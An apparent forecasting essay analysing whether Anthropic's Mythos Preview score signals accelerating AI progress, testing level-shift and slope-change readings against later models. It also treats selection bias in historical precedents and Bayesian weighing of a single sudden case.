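Greenblatt's figures imply that *e* is about 0.40, so productivity would have to rise only 5.6-fold to double the pace of progress. Anthropic's figures imply that *e* is about 0.19, so productivity would have to rise 40-fold, and a fourfold gain would speed up progress by only 30%. Someone who accepts the survey could therefore think the threshold is close or far away, depending on which figures they use. METR later suspected that staff had overestimated their gains.

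Finally, Anthropic looked into early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. The contributions were real but smaller than people first thought, and in some cases the model had carefully carried out a method that a person had specified. Anthropic admits that it followed up only the positive claims, so it may have missed cases where the model contributed more than anyone noticed.

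### An extrapolation to monthly doublings

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* works out what would happen if the new pace continued. It uses the *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI completes half of the time. This had been doubling about every three months. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours.
2. At the steeper slope, the two months to Mythos Preview contained about 8.6 months of ordinary progress. That is 2.86 doublings, which gives a time horizon of 87 hours.
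3. The middle of the range of slope ratios is about 3, so the time horizon would now double every month instead of every three.
4. After seven more doublings, by the end of 2026, it would be 11,136 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

The forecaster thought this was unlikely and that Mythos Preview was probably an outlier, and warned against putting much confidence in so little data. The calculation is still useful because it shows how much the forecast depends on how one data point is interpreted. If the model did reach 87 hours but the old three-month doubling then resumed, the time horizon would be about 440 hours, or 11 working weeks, after seven months. The two forecasts differ by a factor of 25, even though both start from the same score.

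### A larger model and better hacking

The jump may have happened simply because Mythos Preview was a bigger model. Leaks suggested that it belonged to a new tier above Opus, and Greenblatt thought that Anthropic had scaled up or improved the first stage of training. If so, the jump might be like AlphaGo Zero's, where unusual spending on computing power explained part of the lead, and progress could return to its old pace once spending did. But Greenblatt's guess at the computing power used roughly matches the long-run trend for leading AI models. Size could therefore explain the whole jump only if Anthropic had previously been below that trend. Otherwise, part of the jump would have to come from better methods.

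The jump was also larger in some skills than in others. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether an AI can turn a software flaw into a working attack, and concludes that Mythos Preview was a major advance at this. The model reproduced 83% of the 1,507 known flaws in one benchmark, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6. *How good is Mythos?* reviews other outside tests, and some of their results are compatible with the model being anywhere from exactly on trend to several months ahead.

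Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. A small improvement in reliability at each step can produce this kind of apparent leap. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time and can't retry, it completes all 32 about 3% of the time. At 98%, it completes them about half the time.

### Testing the reading

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. By then it had fitted a line through its record-setting models up to Opus 4.6, which rose by 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above this line, within the margin of error. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it, which is

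5.8 ÷ 13.6 = 0.43 years

or roughly five months of progress. This is less than the forecaster's estimate, which put 8.6 months of progress into two and so put the model more than six months ahead.

Anthropic's rule, published with the original result, was to count only models that set a new record. Opus 4.7 did not set one, so under that rule its place on the old trend did not show that the jump had disappeared. It also came nine days after Mythos Preview, too soon for that model to have helped much with its development. Opus 4.8, the next in that line, was also on the old trend. Both results fit the idea that the gain came from a larger class of model, but they don't prove it.

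Mythos Preview's score could be a level shift, a slope change or a temporary bump, with the next record attempt falling back to the old trend line, and other readings may be possible. The first proper test of these readings came with Mythos 5 on June 9. The table lists the predictions under each of the three, starting from Mythos Preview's score. The last column gives predictions for Mythos 5.1, released on September 1.

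| Reading | Points a year | Gain after 63 days (Mythos 5) | Gain after 147 days (Mythos 5.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary bump | 13.6, from the old line | −3.5 | −0.3 |
| Level shift | 13.6 | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| Milder slope change | 28.8 | 5.0 | 11.6 |
| Steep slope change | 67.4 | 11.6 | 27.1 |
| **Actual gain** | | **2.4** | **about 4.9** |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 gives the model a score of 161.29, against 158.91 for the best version of Mythos Preview. The gain of 2.4 points is almost exactly what a level shift predicts. Anthropic also interpreted it as a level shift, arguing that compounding acceleration would have put Mythos 5 further from the old trend. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and also found the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, although the tasks were too easy to show the model's limits.

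The match is less impressive once we allow for error. The 95% interval for Mythos 5 runs from 157.32 to 165.39, which includes the milder slope's prediction of about 163.9 but falls well short of the steep slope's 170.5. The interval for Mythos Preview runs from 156.19 to 162.84. If the errors in the two scores are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the margin of error on the gain is about 5.2 points either way. The observed gain is then about 400 times as likely under a level shift as under the steep slope, 11 times as likely as under a temporary bump, and only 1.6 times as likely as under the milder slope.

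Even these ratios may be too high. Anthropic calculated its intervals by repeatedly refitting the index to a random 80% of the benchmarks. These selections overlap heavily, so the results vary less than they would with a fresh set of benchmarks each time. The standard correction roughly doubles the margin of error, which lowers the ratio against the steep slope from about 400 to between 4 and 5. But both models were scored on many of the same benchmarks, so some of the error should cancel out when we subtract one score from the other. The June result is hardly evidence against the milder slope. It is evidence against the steep slope, but its strength depends on details that Anthropic hasn't published.

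### Versions 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 gives that model a score of 161.98 and lowers the score for Mythos 5 from 161.29 to 159.46. The score fell because Anthropic recalculates every score when it adds models and benchmarks, not because Mythos 5 had changed. The revision of 1.8 points was three-quarters as large as the gain measured in the June test. Comparing the June score for Mythos 5 with the September score for Mythos 5.1 gives a gain of only 0.7 points, while comparing their September scores gives 2.5.

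Adding the gain in the June report to the gain in the September report gives about 4.9 points since Mythos Preview. A level shift predicts 5.5 and the milder slope 11.6. This is a rough sum, because the two gains come from different fits, and the interval for Mythos 5.1 extends all the way up to 169.00. The milder slope is still possible, but it now fits clearly worse. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was "a one-time event that shifted the entire trend line upward". An outside review, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, also put the new model right on the trend of the Mythos era. (Fable is Anthropic's name for the same model with stricter safeguards.)

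The scores are too noisy to rank models with similar scores. In July, Anthropic described Opus 5 as no more capable overall than Fable 5. In September, Opus 5 scored 160.73 on the index, about 1.3 points above Mythos 5, with an interval almost ten points wide.

Overall scores can also hide a jump in a skill that matters more for takeoff. METR tested Mythos 5.1 on an AI research task, a contest to train a small language model quickly, and found that the model did markedly better than Anthropic's earlier public models. The result was consistent with an above-trend gain in some research skills, though Anthropic may have trained the model on similar tasks. Mythos 5.1 remained below expert level on work that needed more judgement.

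So the shifted line held through September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on November 9. METR (2026) called it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, mainly because of its performance in the same training contest. That judgement alone doesn't put Mythos 5.2 above the shifted line, since models on the line also improve and "substantial" doesn't specify a number of points.

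### A straight line and a faster laboratory

The index seems to conflict with METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, adds that the speed-up could be as much as threefold, and objects to Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 is still below the threshold for automated research.

The index and METR's estimate can both be right. The index covers models that Anthropic has finished and scored, while METR had a lot of internal information about research still under way. Anthropic said in September that its indicators lag and would have trouble detecting very recent acceleration. It also had at least two models that it didn't plan to release, neither of which was Mythos 5.1.

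A straight trend line doesn't show that AI contributes little to progress. If each gain takes more research than the last, AI could be doing a growing share of the work while the line stays straight. Anthropic believes its use of recent models has been a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress.

The measured pace also depends on the starting point. If Opus 4.6 was on the old trend line, the index rose by about 13 points between its release in February and the release of Mythos 5.1 in September. That is 1.7 times the old rate, even though growth after Mythos Preview was close to normal. A jump of the same size every seven months would keep the average at that level. Repeated level shifts would then amount to a change in slope, so when Anthropic calls the jump a "one-time event", it is partly forecasting that no similar jump will follow soon.

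### Writing the readings down first

When Mythos Preview was the latest point, no analysis of its score could separate a level shift from a slope change, because both put it 5.8 points above the old line. They differ only in what comes next. The time needed to tell them apart is roughly

wait = margin of error on the gain ÷ (new slope − old slope)

With a margin of 5.2 points, testing the steep slope requires a wait of about five weeks, and testing the milder one about four months. Mythos 5 arrived after nine weeks, long enough to test the steep slope but not the milder one. If the margin is twice as wide, both waits double.

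While waiting, people can write down what each reading predicts. In April, Anthropic promised to keep monitoring the trend but didn't say what score would count as acceleration. In June, when it already had the result, it explained what acceleration would have looked like. The slopes in the table above date from April, so they weren't adjusted to fit Mythos 5, but nobody had committed to using them as a test.

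A useful prediction would also have specified which models count, since the result for Opus 4.7 suggested a temporary bump and the result for Mythos 5 suggested a level shift. It would have required scores from a single fit, because switching between reports can turn a gain of 2.5 points into one of 0.7, and it would have stated how large a gain favours each reading. For Mythos 5.2, released 216 days after Mythos Preview, the total gain would be about 8 points under a level shift and about 17 under the milder slope. The 9-point difference is larger than June's margin of error, so scores for both models from the same fit would be a much better test than any single report so far.

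## How striking cases are chosen and how they change beliefs

People argued about Mythos Preview because it scored above the trend. Opus 4.7 scored on the trend, so it gave people little reason to write about acceleration. Much the same selection affects which older events people remember and cite. It can make sudden change look more common than it is and make the wrong things look like its causes.

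### How an event becomes a precedent

An abrupt event is easy to cite because it has a date and usually a name, which gradual changes lack. A writer can cite the atomic bomb by saying "Hiroshima", but has to put together a table of tonnages to cite the growth of ships.

Advocates also tend to stop looking too soon. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, suspect that people who forecast by analogy search until they find a case that supports their forecast, and then give up the search. They describe how the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, by comparing it with a single port, Milford Haven in Wales. Two researchers objected that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil. (This is a memorable story partly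 because it ended badly, so it is a selected case too.)

Some cases come up because they are in the news. When Christiano and colleagues discussed takeoff in September 2021, Yudkowsky argued that sensible investors would not make AI's economic effects arrive early and smoothly. His example was Evergrande, a Chinese property company whose troubles were shaking markets that week, although he had read about them several weeks before. Christiano added that the wider market had fallen 1.5% since Friday, after drifting down 2.5% over the previous two weeks. Yudkowsky answered that 2% was close to noise and that he had meant the larger swings around Evergrande itself. If they had talked a month earlier, he would probably have used a different example.

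### Reference class tennis

In reference class tennis, Yudkowsky cites Bitcoin, the Wright brothers and AlphaFold, and Christiano answers with ships, computers and world output. These lists don't cleanly separate technologies that arrive suddenly from those that improve gradually. Aeroplanes are on both. Yudkowsky cites the Wright brothers' machine, the first that could fly at all, while Christiano counts aeroplanes as gradual because the first one had to become much better before it mattered. Christiano also counts ships as gradual, yet the *Great Eastern* was one of the largest jumps AI Impacts found.

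The lists differ mainly in the size of the thing they describe. Yudkowsky tends to pick the first working example of something, while Christiano picks a whole industry or economy over many decades. Christiano described their disagreement as one between "innovation" and "industry". Both lists can be accurate, because almost any industry contains some abrupt inventions and almost any invention belongs to an industry that grew fairly smoothly. Bitcoin can be described either way. Alexander points out that it was a new kind of money that made some people very rich, but that it may only have kept the technology industry's profits growing at their usual rate after smartphones matured.

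Christiano and Yudkowsky also each think their own list of precedents is the normal one. Christiano thought most past technologies supported him, and guessed that Yudkowsky thought most of history pointed to a fast takeoff and only an odd choice of comparison pointed to a slow one. Yudkowsky wondered whether people who like smooth graphs look for industries that have them. He made an exception for world output, which he thought anyone would choose, but said it was smooth because it adds up many things and has many bottlenecks. Christiano denied that anyone had hand-picked the gradual cases, since people had been looking at every example they could find. AI Impacts' survey gives him some support, because most of the trends it examined had no large jump, even though people had nominated them as likely to contain one.

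Yudkowsky had already collected most of these examples in 2013. He concluded that they contradicted each other too much to settle anything, and that people should reason about how AI would work instead. Alexander has some sympathy with this, but complains that Yudkowsky kept bringing up chimpanzees even though he had given up analogies.

A better way to prevent cherry-picking is to fix the set of cases before judging them. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* does this for the two men's predictions. To avoid picking especially good or bad ones, the reviewer used a single document, about 700 pages of their debate from 2008 to 2013, and considered only questions on which strong evidence had since arrived. The reviewer then asked which man's view would have left a believer more surprised by what followed.

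Yudkowsky did better on two of the clearest questions. He had dismissed Cyc, a project to build AI by typing in millions of facts by hand, and he had expected AI to arrive before anyone could copy a human brain into a computer. Hanson did better on three others. He had expected AI systems to become similar enough to share what they learned, and improvements in one project to help the rest, and he had put more weight on computing power. The reviewer concluded that Hanson probably came out a little ahead, though this depended on how much each topic counted. The reviewer still had to decide which statements were predictions, and admitted to skimming some parts. But the review showed that people's memories of the debate differed from what the two men had written, which trading examples would not have revealed.

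### Choosing cases by their outcome

Political scientists call the most serious version of this problem *selecting on the dependent variable*, which means choosing cases because they had the outcome one wants to explain. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, showed how this can affect conclusions by testing well-known arguments on a wider set of cases.

Scholars had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico because their economies had grown unusually fast. All five governments had also kept tight control of workers and unions, and many scholars concluded that this control had helped growth. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on how severely they repressed labour, and compared the scores with growth in output per person between 1960 and 1982. The table shows how much of the variation in growth the repression score accounts for.

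| Countries compared | Share of variation in growth accounted for |
|---|---|
| Seven countries in East Asia | 56% |
| Developing countries generally | 7%, with slightly *lower* growth where repression was higher |
| Developing countries at least as advanced as South Korea | 1% |

Specialists on East Asia used the countries they knew and did not choose them for their growth rates. But East Asian economies grew by an average of 5.2% a year over the period, compared with 1.0% in Africa, so choosing the region had nearly the same effect as choosing fast growers.

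The same thing could happen to someone who studies "famous inventions" to learn how technologies develop. If suddenness helps make an invention famous, sudden inventions will be overrepresented in that group, even though nobody considered the speed of progress when choosing its members.

Selecting cases this way can also suggest false causes. Suppose 10 of 100 inventions were sudden, and small teams made 60 of the 100. If team size doesn't affect suddenness, we should expect small teams to have made about six of the ten sudden ones. Someone who studies only those ten will notice that most came from small teams, as Bitcoin and the Wright brothers' aeroplane did, and may conclude that small teams cause jumps. But if small teams made six of the sudden inventions, they also made 54 of the other 90, so 10% of both small and large teams' inventions were sudden.

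Geddes's next example is closer to the argument about thresholds. The sociologist Theda Skocpol argued from the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions that foreign military threats set off revolutions in societies with a certain structure. She also looked at some countries that had no revolution, but not to test the link with foreign threats. Geddes found several Latin American countries with roughly that structure and counted the times they had lost a war and been invaded or lost territory. Of these eight defeats, only Bolivia's in 1935 was followed by a revolution within 20 years. Mexico and Nicaragua had revolutions without any recent defeat.

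The equivalent for takeoff would be to count feedback loops that died out. The nuclear chain reaction shows that a loop can run away, but estimating how often that happens also requires counting the loops that got little attention.

Stopping a history at an unusual moment has the same effect. The economist Albert Hirschman ended a study of Chilean inflation in 1961, after the rate had fallen from 33% in 1959 to 5% in 1960 and 10% in 1961. He suggested that the country's competing groups were learning that they gained nothing by pushing up prices. Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found no sign that they had learned this. The forecaster who extrapolated from Mythos Preview's score when it was the newest available faced the same risk.

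Geddes didn't claim to have refuted any of these theories. Her scores were rough, and she thought that studies of dramatic cases were excellent for finding possible causes but not for testing them. *Insights and Pitfalls* argues that selection bias matters even to researchers who only want to explain a single case and don't care whether their findings generalise. That seems right for AlphaGo. To find out why it was sudden, one has to compare it with something that wasn't, which is why the history of chess programs is useful.

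### Memory and judgements of frequency

Even people who never read the debate remember a biased sample of history. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which they called the *availability heuristic*. It usually works, because common things are easier to recall than rare ones, but other things affect recall too.

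In one experiment, people listened to a list of 39 names. Nineteen belonged to famous people of one sex and 20 to less famous people of the other. Of the 99 people asked which sex had more names on the list, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Another group wrote down the names they could remember, on average 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 others.

In a second experiment, 152 people judged whether each of five letters appears more often first or third in English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people judged the first position more likely for most of them. Words that begin with K are easier to think of than words with K in third place, such as "ask". Tversky and Kahneman found that paying people for accurate answers made no difference.

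Applied to technology, the first experiment suggests a real but limited effect. Suppose 10 technologies in 100 jumped far ahead of their trends, and people remember those 10 as well as they remembered famous names (65% of them) and the other 90 as well as the less famous names (42%). Jumps would then make up about 15% of the technologies they remember, instead of 10%. For jumps to make up half, people would have to be nine times as likely to remember a sudden technology as a gradual one. That is possible, since hardly anyone learns the history of ship tonnage, but we can't determine whether it is true from an experiment on names.

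The same paper also describes a bias that could work in the opposite direction, making people expect too slow a takeoff. Tversky and Kahneman gave people five seconds to estimate a product written on a blackboard. The median estimate was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 512 for the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. People seem to have done the first few steps and extrapolated, without realizing how fast the total would grow. Someone who imagines recursive self-improvement by picturing the first few rounds could easily underestimate its speed for the same reason.

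### Vivid cases against statistics

How much a case changes people's beliefs is a separate question from availability, which concerns whether they remember it. In 1980 the psychologists Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett gave people a detailed story about a woman who had been on welfare for many years and was misusing the system. They told some readers that she was typical of welfare recipients and others that she was not. Macmillan's *The Persuasive Power of Anecdotes* reports that the story made attitudes to welfare less positive in both groups. The psychologists found a similar pattern when people watched an interview with a prison guard and then judged guards in general.

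People have more reason to learn from a case they are told is typical than from one they are told is unusual, yet the warning that a case was unusual made surprisingly little difference. If people treat technology the same way, adding "of course, the atomic bomb was exceptional" to an argument about takeoff will do little to limit the bomb's influence on the audience.

However, one famous experiment on the power of single cases is still only one study. In 1982 Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the research on vividness and found surprisingly little support for the idea that vivid information is more persuasive. Experiments usually found no difference in persuasiveness between colourful and dull wording, or between messages with and without pictures. Case histories were an exception, and often had more influence than statistics. But Taylor and Thompson doubted that vividness was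 the reason, since people may simply be bad at using statistics. They thought vivid information was most likely to have an advantage when it competed with duller information for someone's attention.

Later researchers pooled the experiments that compared anecdotes with statistics. In 1997 Mike Allen and Raymond Preiss found that statistics were slightly more persuasive on average. In 2020 Traci Freling and colleagues found that which was more persuasive depended on how emotionally involved people were. Anecdotes were more persuasive when the subject was a severe threat or concerned people's health or their own lives, and statistics were more persuasive when the audience had little at stake.

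The takeoff debate has several features that favour anecdotes. Many participants think their lives are at stake, and the relevant base rates are little known and hard to interpret. But many people who follow the debate enjoy statistics, and they may be less easily moved by a striking case than students reading about welfare. None of these experiments measured beliefs about AI takeoff, so we can only guess how large the effect is in this debate and whom it affects.

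### Listing several analogies

If people are going to use analogies anyway, they might at least use them more carefully. Green and Armstrong tested a way of doing this:

1. Experts read a description of a real conflict, with the names disguised.
2. They list as many similar past cases as they can.
3. They note similarities and differences, and rate each case from 0 to 10 for similarity.
4. They match the outcome of each past case to one of the possible outcomes of the conflict.
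5. Someone else applies a fixed rule, which takes the outcome of the most similar case as the forecast.

The eight conflicts included a pay dispute with nurses, a hostile takeover bid and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. Each had three to six possible outcomes, so guessing would be right 28% of the time.

| Method | Number of forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgement | 106 | 32% |
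| Structured analogies, all experts | 97 | 46% |
| Expert gave one analogy | 53 | 38% |
| Expert gave two or more | 44 | 56% |
| Expert gave two or more, and had direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |

*Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007), the journal version, gives the same figures for unaided judgement, for structured analogies overall and for the best group. Structured analogies were more accurate than unaided judgement in seven of the eight conflicts.

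This is encouraging, but weaker evidence for the method than the table suggests. Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the two methods at random. They also counted forecasts as unaided when experts had tried the method but could think of no analogies, which accounts for 44 of the 106 unaided forecasts. An expert who can think of several similar disputes may know more about disputes, and might have forecast better without the method too. The study also covered only eight conflicts, and with 46% of forecasts correct, most were still wrong.

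Experts who had listed their analogies sometimes ignored them when they made their own forecasts. In the 22 cases where an expert's forecast contradicted the analogies, the expert was right 25% of the time, while a rule that used only the closest analogy would have been right 45% of the time. When Green and Armstrong tried four ways of combining all the analogies instead, accuracy fell to about 40%. So a forecast from one case can be more accurate than a forecast from many, provided someone has first listed the alternatives and rated their similarity. People who argue from AlphaGo or the Industrial Revolution usually haven't done this.

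A structured procedure also can't correct a biased list. Green and Armstrong later applied their method to warnings about global warming, which they compared with 26 earlier alarms. Gelman (2013), in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, liked the idea and checked the two alarms he knew something about, one of which was radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. Green and Armstrong had scored the warnings about radon as wrong in direction, which would mean that radon in the home saves lives. As far as Gelman knew, most experts believed it caused several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States. One of his readers noticed that none of the 26 alarms was scored "accurate".

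With a list like that, the method could only forecast that the latest alarm was false too. Perhaps people stop calling a warning an "alarm" once it turns out to be correct, in which case a search for past alarms will mostly find mistakes. Someone who searches for past "breakthroughs" to forecast AI has the opposite problem and will mostly find successes. The error is also harder to discover for AI, because nobody can yet score an analogy for takeoff, whereas Green and Armstrong knew how their eight conflicts had ended and could score every forecast.

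### Changes in forecasts about AI

Some direct evidence shows people changing their minds about AI, but it is hard to tell how much of the change came from striking cases.

The evidence closest to takeoff comes from the 2021 debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano. The forecasting site Metaculus had a question on whether takeoff will be slow by Christiano's output test, and the forecast fell by about 4% after the debate, to 69%. If that means four percentage points, the odds on a slow takeoff fell from about 2.7 to 1 to about 2.2 to 1, so forecasters treated the whole debate as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 in favour of Yudkowsky. Rafael Harth also surveyed people on a scale from 1 (strongly for Christiano) to 9 (strongly for Yudkowsky), and the median moved from 5 to 7. This shift looks much larger but is hard to compare with the first, because the respondents may be quite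 different from the forecasters on Metaculus and the scale measures agreement with two people rather than probability.

The debate contained almost no new facts. AlphaGo was five years old and the atomic bomb was 76. The shift may have come from Yudkowsky's memorable examples, or from his point that regulation could keep AI's early effects out of the output figures. That point bears directly on the Metaculus question, and it gave anyone who had not considered it a good reason to lower their forecast without putting any weight on chimpanzees or bombs. Neither the survey nor the Metaculus figure can distinguish between the two explanations.

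AI researchers changed their forecasts more dramatically a little later. Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed them in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The date by which the researchers as a group gave this a 50% chance barely moved between the first two surveys, from 2061 to 2060. In the third, which had 2,778 respondents, it was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the survey about a year before.

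Between the last two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and then GPT-4. These releases were evidence of progress, since they showed that one system could do many kinds of task that earlier ones could not. They were also unusually vivid, because researchers could talk to the systems. But the surveys measured the change in forecasts, not the reasons for it. The third survey also drew on researchers from a wider set of conferences, so the change may partly reflect who was asked.

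The wording of the question mattered even more than the year's news. When researchers in the 2023 survey were asked about machines taking over every *occupation* instead of every task, the date was 2116, 69 years later, though the two questions sound very similar. A vivid example could easily shift beliefs held this loosely. These are also forecasts of when AI will reach a certain level, and a person can bring that date forward without changing their view of how fast progress will be afterwards.

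The November 2026 revisions are easier to assess, at least for the AI Futures Project, because its forecasters explained their reasons. Before then, even the forecaster with the earliest date gave only a 50% chance that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. All of them now think 2027 is likely, barring a deliberate slowdown, mainly because of METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up. Nextgov/FCW reported that month that the forecasting group Sentinel had also moved its date for superhuman AI, from 2031 to about 2028.

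METR's estimate is a much better reason to update than a resemblance to some past invention. It measures the feedback loop that the argument for a fast takeoff depends on, in the industry where the takeoff would happen. AI would be unlikely to have sped up a leading company's research this much if the loop were weak, so the likelihood ratio should be well above 1. But this is one estimate for one company, based partly on information outsiders can't see, and the update should shrink if METR revises it.

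To measure the effect of vividness itself, researchers would have to keep the evidence the same and change only how it is presented. Hamill and her colleagues' design would work. One group of forecasters could read about a named model, with a description of what it did and how surprised its developers were. Another could see the same model as an unnamed point on a graph, with the same score and margin of error. Half of each group would also learn that most models released that year were on trend. If the forecasters who read the story moved further towards a fast takeoff than those who saw the graph, the difference could not be due to the evidence, because everyone would have had the same score.

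## Calculating the weight of one case

Even a forecaster who isn't swayed by a good story has to decide how much one sudden case should change her view. In principle, she can use the likelihood ratio to decide, but its two probabilities depend on how she found the case and how closely it resembles AI. Her conclusion also depends on what she believed beforehand and how firmly.

We can compare two hypotheses about technologies whose progress has the same causes as AI's. Under the *jumpy* hypothesis, 30% of their trends contain a large jump at some point, compared with only 3% under the *smooth* hypothesis. These figures are illustrative, as are any other inputs to the calculations that don't come from a named source.

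### How the case was found

If the forecaster picks one of these trends at random and finds a jump, the likelihood ratio in favour of the jumpy hypothesis is 0.30 ÷ 0.03 = 10, which is strong evidence.

Hardly anyone finds a precedent this way. Suppose instead that a friend searches *n* trends and tells her only that at least one of them jumped. The chance that a search finds nothing is 0.7ⁿ if the jumpy hypothesis is true and 0.97ⁿ if the smooth one is, so the ratio becomes

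(1 − 0.7ⁿ) ÷ (1 − 0.97ⁿ)

| Trends searched | Chance of finding a jump, jumpy | Chance of finding a jump, smooth | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 3% | 10 |
| 5 | 83% | 14% | 5.9 |
| 10 | 97% | 26% | 3.7 |
| 38 | Nearly 100% | 69% | 1.5 |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 95% | 1.05 |

The friend may describe the same jump in every row. The jump is very weak evidence if the friend found it by searching 38 trends (the number in AI Impacts' survey), because a search that long would probably have found one even if jumps were rare.

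It can be hard to say how many trends someone has searched. AI Impacts points out that there are many ways to measure progress in a single technology. For the cotton gin, these include the cotton cleaned per minute in a laboratory, the cotton cleaned per worker per day, the cost of cleaning a dollar's worth of cotton, and the number of injuries. Someone who tries all four and reports the most abrupt has searched more than one trend, but fewer than four independent ones, because the measures tend to move together.

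People may also search until they find a jump and then stop, as Green and Armstrong suspect forecasters do with analogies. Someone who does this will nearly always find one, so the useful evidence is the number of smooth trends that came before it. The ratio is 10 if the first trend they look at has a jump, and each smooth trend before the jump multiplies it by 0.7 ÷ 0.97, or about 0.72. If the first jump is in the eighth trend, the ratio is about 1. If it is in the fifteenth, the search favours the *smooth* hypothesis by nearly 10 to 1.

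A full count of the jumps is better still. Exactly one jump in 38 trends would favour the smooth hypothesis by about 17,000 to 1, whereas knowing only that at least one trend jumped slightly favours the jumpy one. The count starts to favour the jumpy hypothesis at five jumps. AI Impacts published a full count of 12 jumps in 38 trends, but we shouldn't take the resulting odds of 200 million to 1 for the jumpy hypothesis at face value. People had nominated many of these technologies because they looked abrupt, so neither 30% nor 3% is the right probability of a jump for them.

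In most arguments about takeoff, nobody has counted how many cases were searched to find the precedent. People cite the famous jumps they remember, and they were bound to find human evolution, because without it nobody would be here to look.

### How relevant the case is

So far the forecaster has assumed that the precedent shares AI's causes. Suppose there is only a probability *s* that it does. If it doesn't, it had some probability *q* of jumping for reasons of its own, whichever hypothesis about AI is true. With p₁ and p₀ as the chances of a jump under the jumpy and smooth hypotheses, the likelihood ratio for a randomly chosen case is

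(s·p₁ + (1 − s)·q) ÷ (s·p₀ + (1 − s)·q)

If *s* is 20% and *q* is 10%, the top is 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.14 and the bottom is 0.006 + 0.08 = 0.086. The ratio falls from 10 to about 1.6. The relevance has to be high before a case recovers much of its original weight:

| Probability that the case shares AI's causes | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1 |
| 20% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 3.1 |
| 80% | 5.9 |
| 100% | 10 |

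The ratio also depends on *q*. The atomic bomb was very likely to be abrupt whatever is true of AI, because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. If we set *q* at 95% for the bomb and keep *s* at 20%, the ratio is only 1.07. If *q* were 1%, the ratio would be 4.9, because a jump that would otherwise be very surprising is evidence that the case shares AI's causes.

The same formula works for gradual precedents if we replace each probability of a jump with the probability of no jump. Even a fully relevant smooth trend, chosen at random, favours the smooth hypothesis by only 0.97 ÷ 0.70, or 1.4, because most trends are smooth under both hypotheses. About seven such trends would cancel one randomly chosen jump. With *s* at 20%, the ratio for a smooth trend falls to 1.06. Christiano's examples of chess engines and ships are therefore individually weak evidence, and he needs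 a large, fairly chosen collection of them to make his case.

Search and relevance also have to be considered together. If a friend searches 38 trends, each with a 20% chance of sharing AI's causes, and reports that at least one jumped, we use 0.14 and 0.086 as the chances of a jump in each trend:

(1 − 0.86³⁸) ÷ (1 − 0.914³⁸) ≈ 1.03

Someone who gave the jumpy hypothesis a 20% chance should now give it 20.5%.

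### How firmly one believed the old rate

Two fixed rates keep the arithmetic simple, but the true rate of jumps could be anything from 0 to 100%. A *beta prior* describes someone's initial belief about an unknown rate with two numbers, *a* and *b*. They work like imaginary past observations, with *a* jumps and *b* smooth trends. The expected rate is a ÷ (a + b), and after one real jump it becomes

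(a + 1) ÷ (a + b + 1)

The best-known version sets both numbers to 1, which treats every possible rate as equally likely. This gives *Laplace's rule*, which Pierre-Simon Laplace used to estimate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow. After *k* successes in *n* trials, the probability of another success is (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2). If the only precedent was sudden, the rule gives a probability of two-thirds that the next case will be sudden.

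The rule starts from an expected rate of 50%. That may be reasonable for someone who knows nothing about technology, but anyone who has looked at much of its history believes that large jumps are far less common.

Suppose two forecasters both start with an expected rate of 1%. The first has a weak prior, with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 9.9, and the second has a strong one, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 99. After a single jump, the first expects a rate of 10% and the second expects 2%. The table also shows how their expected rates change with more data. The third column uses the stricter estimate from Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities*, which is 4 large jumps in 50 technologies. The last column uses a hypothetical sample ten times as large with the same share of jumps.

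| Prior | Before any data | After 1 jump in 1 case | After 4 in 50 | After 40 in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 50% | 67% | 9.6% | 8.2% |
| Weak, mean 1% | 1% | 10% | 6.8% | 7.9% |
| Strong, mean 1% | 1% | 2% | 3.3% | 6.8% |

With 500 cases, the three forecasters nearly agree. With one case, their answers run from 2% to 67%, so the prior determines almost everything.

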